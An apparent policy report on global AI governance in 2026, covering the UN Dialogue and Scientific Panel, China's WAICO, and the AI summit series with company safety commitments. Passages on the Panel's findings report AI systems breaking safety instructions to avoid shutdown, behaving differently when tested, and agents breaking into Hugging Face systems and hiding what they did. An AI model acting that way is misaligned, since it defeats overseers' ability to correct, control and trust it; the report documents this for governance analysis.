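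Legal scholars examined the Geneva speeches in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. They found no mention of human rights in the joint statement of the G77 and China, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. They found very little in any of the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. They thought access to AI was the one recurring theme likely to produce commitments.

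What governments have formally agreed is limited to the three resolutions and the Compact. They did not adopt a joint declaration in Geneva. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, which records what they observed. It describes four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

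- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills remain, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

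Of the four areas of convergence, only the first mentions risk, and only as a condition. None is about preventing catastrophic accidents or loss of control. Participants did discuss these subjects. In the safety session, panellists said that developers often build safeguards without good evidence that they work, and that safeguards need attention throughout a system's life. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil-society groups wanted the summary to include bans, including on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They also asked for a ban on AI that uses lethal force, much of which lies outside the Dialogue's mandate. The four areas of convergence include no such bans.

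### The Panel's first findings and its September warning

The Panel had only three months between its first meeting and its preliminary report, which it presented on the opening day in Geneva. The report's main conclusion about safety is that AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of measuring or controlling them. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concluded that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow instructions.

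The report also examines who controls AI and who gains from it. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. The Panel argues that the AI divide is partly about influence, because a country that rents foreign models has little control over their safeguards or how well they suit local needs.

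Access to AI alone often brings less benefit than hoped. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and this saved patients' sight because clinics were there to treat them afterwards. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those who used a version designed to give hints did 127 per cent better. When researchers later assessed what the students had learned, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than expected, and the hints had reduced this harm.

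Some of the evidence concerns both safety and development. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages for which they had little training data than in English. The Panel also cites a translation system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An English-only safety test would miss both problems. Better language data would make the systems safer and more useful for people who speak these languages.

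In September the Panel's first thematic brief examined how AI agents in OpenAI's tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September, the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The incident showed that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. It concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

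The brief argues in that sentence only that stopping this incident is no proof that people could stop a more capable system. This claim is well supported, and much more modest than a forecast. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that introduces the brief, also argues for cooperation on the practical ground that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such problems, and left governments to choose.

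Virginia Dignum, a former member of the UN's own advisory body, is among the brief's critics. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure of the model, when it was also a failure of the company that ran the test. They think this draws attention away from corporate liability, which courts already understand. They also find the Panel's workings opaque. The criticism about liability is only partly fair, since the Panel did call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But its mandate would have allowed it to give liability law a prominent place among the options.

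### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026, two days after the Panel's warning, the Security Council met to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting on these risks, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France held the presidency that month and sent its foreign minister to chair. France argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that this brought the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

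Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed these requests but wanted enforceable measures, such as licences for AI companies and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm. The three executives' requests were milder, and companies could meet most of them without slowing down.

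The Council has two advantages over the Dialogue: it can discuss military subjects, and it can impose legal obligations on every UN member. However, the United States and China both hold vetoes, and the American representative warned at the meeting against any drift toward "global governance". A binding rule on advanced AI would need both countries, whose companies it would affect most, to at least refrain from a veto. The briefing created no commitments, but it gave safety a place in the UN that does not depend on the development agenda.

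### The money

The gap between ambition and funding is widest in capacity-building. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the global fund and pointed out that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The target is also more than ten times what the IAEA expects to have for aid this year. Five months later, the Panel's report still described the fund as a proposal by the Secretary-General and recorded no pledges. The co-chairs' areas of convergence call for "sustained investment" but name no sum, donor or date.

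Even the Panel relies on donations. Its report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for money and services, and says it could not have done its work without them. It does not give the amounts. Neither the United States nor China is listed. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* had warned after the 2025 resolution that predictable funding was a precondition for trust in the new bodies. Four donors are enough to pay for a small secretariat, but the Panel would struggle if one or two of them stopped contributing.

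For developing countries, the main weakness of the UN process is that it has not yet secured much of the help they need. The UN has asked for this help in two resolutions and discussed it with most of the world's governments. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to the Geneva meeting, asked for multilateral commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress".

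### Whether a universal forum is worth having

The process produces nothing binding, which is the usual complaint about it. Governments designed it that way, and a demand for binding rules in 2025 would probably have ended the consensus behind the resolution. The slow pace is a more serious complaint. Almost two years passed between the Compact and the first Dialogue, which is a long time in AI. The co-chairs are not expected to seek common understandings on which issues should have priority until the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

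Others object to how the meeting works. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session at which civil-society groups and others asked for more openness about who shapes the agenda and for participation that is more than symbolic. Two days of short speeches on topics ranging from language to human oversight leave little time for bargaining. The advisory body's plan for separate meetings on opportunities and risks would have eased this problem, but it would also have let governments skip the meeting that interested them less.

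The broad agenda appears to have diluted safety more in the Dialogue than in the Panel. Safety had its own session in the Dialogue, where governments have the most influence, but did not emerge as an area of convergence. The Panel, whose members do not represent governments, devoted a large share of its first report and all of its first brief to safety. The broad mandate has thus not kept UN scientists from studying the most extreme risks, but it has so far done little to make governments act on their findings.

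The best argument for the UN is its membership. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that no other forum brings all countries together on formally equal terms, but acknowledges that this inclusiveness makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. Most of the 118 countries that the advisory body counted previously had no seat in such a forum. China's new AI organisation now offers countries a seat too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build an alternative structure, and Guterres attended the new organisation's signing ceremony in Shanghai nine days after the Dialogue closed.

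The UN has already delivered a more modest benefit, a shared evidence base. Much of the science was available elsewhere, notably in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. But all UN members took part in creating the Panel, so a government that dislikes its findings cannot easily dismiss them as the work of a rich countries' club. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations before New York.

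Helping developing countries oversee AI could serve both the capacity-building and safety agendas. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, told the Geneva meeting that the lack of oversight capacity was "one of the least-discussed AI divides", eTrade for all reported. These countries need help to evaluate models, set standards for what their ministries buy, and report incidents. Governments that put capacity-building first could accept such help as aid, and those most worried about safety would gain more places where someone might notice a fault. It would also cost far less than data centres, which matters while there is still no fund to pay for it.

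## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and is now setting up in Shanghai. Its founding members are mostly developing countries, and its main purpose is to spread the use of AI. Much of its agenda overlaps with the UN's. The UN's Global Dialogue is only an annual meeting, whereas WAICO will have a secretariat, membership dues and a council that can make decisions by vote. Safety is one of its stated aims, but little in the founding agreement suggests that members must do anything about it.

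### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 agreement

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called on governments to respect national sovereignty when they supply AI abroad, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. For safety, it proposed that governments test AI systems according to their level of risk and that developers keep the systems under human control. China also backed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China, traces WAICO to two principles in the initiative: respect for sovereignty, and the idea that AI should be a global public good.

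A capacity-building plan followed in 2024. China and Zambia also chair a UN group that promotes such work. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that the group's members include eighty countries and UN entities.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Li warned that without coordination, AI could become the exclusive domain of a few countries and companies, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025). Li also presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers data centres, networks, data standards, sustainable development and safety. It describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. Its safety proposals include risk assessments, a testing system and the sharing of information about threats. The plan is a statement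 of intent and does not bind China or anyone else.

When China first described what WAICO would do, Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later, capacity-building was the first task listed.

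In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the new body. On 16 July, 29 governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. By November there were 38 founding members, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports a private conversation in which a Chinese official said Beijing wants many more.

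SESEC lists the first 37 signatories: sixteen in Asia (where it counts Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. According to a Chinese estimate, they account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. UN figures put their share of the population closer to two-fifths, and more than four in ten people in these countries live in China. No G7 country has signed. India is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that has not signed.

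China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). China was the first country to do so, according to *China é o primeiro país a ratificar* (2026) from the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato. The organisation still needed two more ratifications to exist legally.

### Membership, votes and money

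According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 10 of the agreement opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, though the Council must approve each application. A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes any unpaid dues.

WAICO has two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions of the member states and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and admit non-members as observers. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

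Under Article 7, the Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. The smallest meeting that can take a decision is therefore well short of the full membership:

| Member states | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at that attendance, if all vote |
|---|---|---|
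| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

(Magliveras gives 13 votes for an organisation of 29, but that is just under two-thirds of 20.)

On paper, then, eighteen governments could adopt a decision for all 38 over China's objection. Magliveras mentions no veto and no reserved seats like those on the IAEA's Board. China will instead have influence as the host, the main supplier of technology and probably the largest funder.

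The agreement takes effect once any three states have ratified it, compared with eighteen for the IAEA's Statute. This lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras points out that a three-member organisation could act with only two members present, which would make it effectively bilateral. If one of the two abstained, a single vote would be enough. The problem disappears if most signatories ratify soon, but they have no deadline.

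Article 9 allows WAICO three kinds of income. Members pay annual dues on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and ability to pay. Other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO can also earn "lawful revenue" from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it may charge for services. The Council still has to write the financial rules needed to turn these provisions into a budget.

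### Safety as an aim

Article 2 lists four purposes. WAICO is to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, and narrow the AI divide. The fourth purpose, in Magliveras's rendering, is for members to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" and to promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy".

An aim like this needs some task attached to it before it can change what a government does. Article 3 gives WAICO six functions, all of them civilian:

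- run a platform that matches supply with demand among members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building;
- align members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards;
- support joint science and open-source software;
- promote global AI governance in step with the UN;
- work with other international organisations.

Aligning rules and standards could help with safety if members used this function to agree on, for example, a common test for models that give advice on making pathogens. But none of the listed functions has WAICO inspect developers, collect accident reports or limit what anyone may train. The clearest duty Magliveras identifies for members is paying dues. As far as these articles go, a government could leave a dangerous model in its own country untested and remain a member in good standing.

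The Council might eventually do more. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could produce binding principles without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find WAICO's work hard to ignore. This seems optimistic, because a power to align rules is a weak basis for imposing them, and governments that had joined mainly to get technology would have to vote to restrict their own industries.

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou who supports the organisation, wanted it to have much stronger powers. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing, Huang proposes a WAICO that would write binding standards for high-risk AI, monitor compliance, and evaluate the most advanced models at its own facility. It would start from a general convention and add stricter protocols as governments agreed on them. It would also redistribute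 technology through a transfer fund and a shared pool of computing power. The Council could create some of these mechanisms as subsidiary bodies, but the agreement that governments signed sets up none of them, so it is weaker than Huang's design on both aid and safety.

In Shanghai the day after the signing, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. Chatham House says China's position includes keeping AI under human control and resisting systems that train themselves beyond it. It adds that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. China can pursue all of this at home without WAICO. WAICO's functions do not include the risk-based testing proposed in Xi's 2023 initiative.

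### Training, matching and work with the UN

WAICO has three work priorities, according to SESEC. Capacity-building comes first, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges between officials.

The best-known promise is Xi's offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, from India's World, reports that the places are spread over five years, or 1,000 a year. If WAICO's 37 members other than China shared them equally, each would get about 27 places a year. A small ministry could do a lot with 27 trained officials, but the number is tiny for a country as large as Indonesia or Pakistan.

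The places are not reserved for members, however. According to Chatham House, China plans to provide them through cooperation centres linked to the African Union, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic group. India belongs to the last two. WAICO may therefore not run the Chinese aid programme that accompanied its launch. Basu expects China to use WAICO to consolidate its existing centres, such as one in Laos and one for BRICS in Shanghai.

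The second priority is to match supply with demand, which SESEC describes in general terms as promoting uses of AI that suit national conditions and give practical results. For example, an agriculture ministry might ask for a tool that identifies crop disease from photographs, and a company or university in another member state might offer a model, engineers to adapt it and training for its users. This could save a poor government months of searching. It could also become a sales channel for Chinese AI, because few other members have much advanced AI to offer. The platform's value will depend on details the agreement leaves open, such as whether WAICO checks the products and whether suppliers from outside the membership can bid.

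The third priority is support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as running alongside the UN's own process rather than within it. Basu expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members first, then use it to coordinate their positions in New York and Geneva. Groups of countries often do this at the UN, and 38 of 193 votes would be a useful bloc. Such coordination would give China more influence in the UN's AI talks but might do little to help the talks succeed.

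### Equal standing, no political test, access to technology

Supporters of WAICO argue that it includes countries left out of AI governance. The Economic Daily commentary says that AI is advancing fast while its governance is fragmented and lags behind, with developing countries badly under-represented. The membership list supports the last point, since roughly three-quarters of the first 37 signatories were among the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body had found were in none of seven major AI initiatives. They are founding members of WAICO, will vote on its budget and can elect its chair. Huang argues that this kind of sovereign equality gives poorer states a say that they lack where technologically advanced countries dominate.

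The organisation also sets no political test for membership, such as a shared view of democracy or human rights, and it professes respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", in SESEC's words. Supporters contrast this with American policy, which makes access to advanced chips depend partly on political trust. They gained another example in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, India's World reports. In Shanghai, Xi criticised the "overstretching" of national security and said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo.

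Chinese companies also offer capable open-weight models at low prices to countries that cannot build their own. Xi promised to help the Global South close its AI divide and to prevent "new historical injustice". Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a panel at the conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first need a chance to use the technology. Putting use before regulation is reasonable for a country with no AI industry to regulate, but it is harder to defend for China, whose developers are close behind the American leaders and whose models people around the world already use.

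### Dependence, absent powers and uncertain finances

Many critics worry that members will come to depend on Chinese technology. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls this a "tech trap" in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, comparing it to the debts that some countries took on under China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model may then rent Chinese servers, train its staff on Chinese tools and write its technical rules to fit. Each step makes sense by itself, but together they make it expensive to switch. India's World adds that such habits often outlast formal agreements. Basu also warns that Chinese models might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever the models are used.

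Open-weight models only partly answer this objection. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own machines, and skilled engineers can alter how it behaves, but new versions might stop coming. According to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. If Beijing did restrict exports, none of WAICO's functions would guarantee its members access to new versions.

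Some of the American criticism is about American interests. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of Chinese standards would help Chinese companies export their models and raise costs for American companies. That may well be right, but a Kenyan ministry could see cheaper Chinese software as a gain. The argument is therefore a weaker reason for Kenya to stay out of the organization than for Washington to make a better offer. US programmes for exporting American AI are meant to provide one.

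The G7's absence matters more for safety than for development. China can train officials and supply models without American or European help. But a WAICO safety rule would not bind the American companies that make most of the leading models, and Magliveras expects that the EU, which has its own AI law, will never be interested in joining. A limit that China accepted through WAICO would still help, because China is one of the two countries that matter most. However, China would be slow to accept a limit that did not also bind its American competitors.

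WAICO also lacks funding from the rich countries that have not joined. It has no budget yet, so it is unclear whether it will run its own programmes or mainly endorse Chinese ones. China is the most likely main funder, and the agreement's ban on gifts that distort WAICO's purposes would be hard to apply to the country that proposed those purposes. The IAEA's aid budget is also uncertain, but many governments contribute to it.

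### Why governments joined

Governments have said much less than China about the reasons for joining, but their choice of signatories offers a clue. Brazil sent its minister for management and innovation in public services, Esther Dweck, and South Africa sent its science minister, Blade Nzimande. Kazakhstan's signatory was a deputy prime minister who is also the minister for AI. Togo sent its minister of digital transformation, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). These officials would use the training and the software. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, and Russia sent an official from the president's office, which suggests a more diplomatic purpose. Russia and Iran are under heavy Western sanctions, so they also have an obvious need for suppliers outside the West.

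Six of the first 29 signatories belong to the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of post-Soviet states. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC welcomed WAICO as a step towards AI rules that reflect the interests of countries still building their digital capacity.

Cheap access to Chinese models is probably not the deciding reason to join, because a country can have that without being a member. Indian companies use these models heavily, and executives quoted in India's World say the models can cut the cost of running AI by a factor of ten. India nevertheless sent only a mid-level delegation to Shanghai and did not sign, partly because it distrusts Chinese influence over critical technology. Membership adds a vote, a place on the matching platform and some goodwill in Beijing. It also commits a country to little,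 since members pay dues, have few other visible obligations and can leave after a year's notice.

A government can join WAICO without accepting China's whole view of AI. Basu argues that developing countries deal with several powers at once, and that many see value in human rights safeguards even while they consider China's more state-centred approach. Kenya, for example, signed the WAICO agreement and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States helped found.

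## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments were meeting regularly on AI before the UN Dialogue or WAICO existed. Britain hosted the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India have hosted the others. The series has no founding agreement, permanent secretariat or fixed membership, and each host chooses the guests and most of the agenda.

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 covered almost every use of AI, and 90 countries endorsed its declaration. The series therefore allows a comparison of a narrow agenda with a broad one, but only a rough one, because the hosts and the American government also changed.

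| Summit | Agenda | Who signed | Who did not | Concrete commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No invited government refused | An expert report on the science; a smaller group backed government testing of new models |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' declaration: ten countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety promises from 16 companies; government work on thresholds for severe risk; a network of AI safety institutes |
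| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The US and UK | Current AI, a partnership to fund public-interest AI; a coalition on AI's environmental effects |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Seven themes, from skills and access to energy use | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary initiatives on access; company promises on usage data and multilingual testing |

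### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by accident or on purpose. The United States and China both signed it, which was unusual for a statement on this subject. The declaration also praised AI's potential for health, education and development, but the governments promised action only on risk. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, which led to the International AI Safety Report.

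On the second day, Britain brought together the main AI companies and a smaller group of leaders, without China. They agreed that governments should help test new models for dangerous abilities before and after release. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this gave the summit two tiers from the start, a wider group that signed the declaration and a smaller one that discussed testing.

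South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit six months later and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. China took part but did not sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, points out that China did not rule out taking part in future, and it signed again in Paris.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers at Seoul also agreed to work with companies and researchers on proposals for when a model's abilities should count as a severe risk, and to discuss them before the French summit. Common thresholds would have mattered because the companies' promises, made the day before, left each company to set its own.

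### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China. The chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

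Each company promised to publish a safety framework about severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes what such a framework must do:

- assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how the company chose them;
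- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security against theft of the model;
- set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold.

The last item contains the strongest promise, that the company will "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold. Under the other commitments, which concern accountability, companies must assign responsibility and resources for all this, report publicly on their progress, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

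For example, one threshold in Anthropic's framework in December 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests showed that a model had this ability, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against theft and misuse. If it could not apply them, the framework provided for a halt.

The commitments have two weaknesses. They are voluntary, and the companies write the standards by which they will be judged. The Seoul text says that companies should take account of advice from "trusted actors" when setting thresholds, but no government has to approve the thresholds. Companies may also change their approach if they publish the change and give reasons.

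### How many companies kept their promises

Publication is the simplest promise to check. Soon after the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had failed to fulfil at least one component. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the same tracker differently, counting six companies as fully compliant, four as partially compliant and six as falling short.

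The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish their frameworks. Meta and Microsoft both did so in the days before the Paris summit. Others followed, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models.

METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had produced a framework. Several companies elsewhere had not produced one either.

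Publication is a low bar, however. METR also compared what the twelve frameworks contain, and its lists make it possible to count how many include the main elements of the Seoul promise:

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Any framework that METR counts | 12 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
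| All of the above | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, counted even though it had no thresholds and no conditions for stopping. It concentrated on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are real but are not the catastrophic harms that the summit was about.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a much harder test, scoring each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, while the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

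The scores measure companies' documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without any way to measure them. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. An outsider would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise worded this way.

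The most recent evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul. By June 2026 Anthropic and Meta had largely put their frameworks into practice, at least by Anthropic's own account in its survey response, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Mistral and Z.ai had not yet published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two of China's leading developers, had never signed.

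The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and its graders had discretion, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' published policies.

The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their frameworks. But their promise to stop in extreme cases made no exception for a competitor that carries on, so a promise to pause with that exception is weaker than the one they made to governments. These four were among the six companies whose frameworks had all the main elements in December. The other two, Microsoft and G42, were not in the index.

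By the end of 2025, twelve of twenty companies had kept the promise to publish. About half of the twelve had written down everything they agreed at Seoul, but most of these have since retreated from the hardest part of the agreement. This does not prove that any company has trained or released a model that its own rules forbade, though the thresholds are so vague that a breach would be difficult to identify.

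The commitments have had more effect through the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety chapter to send a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Both rules made obligatory a practice that companies had begun voluntarily and the Seoul summit had spread. Mistral has signed the EU code, so it must give regulators a framework that it has not published. Companies in China, the Gulf or South Korea that sell little in Europe or California face no such pressure, and the Seoul commitments are still their main promise on record.

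### Paris and the two refusals

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and invited far more countries. Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90, compared with fewer than 30 at Bletchley. Working groups prepared separate tracks on subjects including the future of work, innovation and culture. The final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its priorities were wider access to AI, open and trustworthy systems, competitive markets, good jobs, lower environmental costs and better international coordination.

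The signatories addressed safety in a short passage, in which they commended the first two summits and "noted" the companies' commitments, whose deadline had just arrived. They did not say which companies had met the deadline or mention the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, for almost opposite reasons. The Trump administration, then three weeks old, never published a detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance made its attitude fairly plain in his speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry, criticised European rules in particular, and said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". News reports at the time said American officials also disliked the statement's language on inclusion, sustainability and global governance.

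The British government said that it agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain signed separate agreements at Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it is unlikely to have objected to the broad agenda. Some critics suspected that Britain simply did not want to side against the United States. Downing Street denied this, and the matter cannot be settled from either government's public statements.

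If both governments' explanations were sincere, the United States feared that the statement would encourage too much governance, while Britain thought it offered too little. A narrower text on dangerous models might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it probably would not have won over Vance, who told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety.

### Access for everyone at New Delhi

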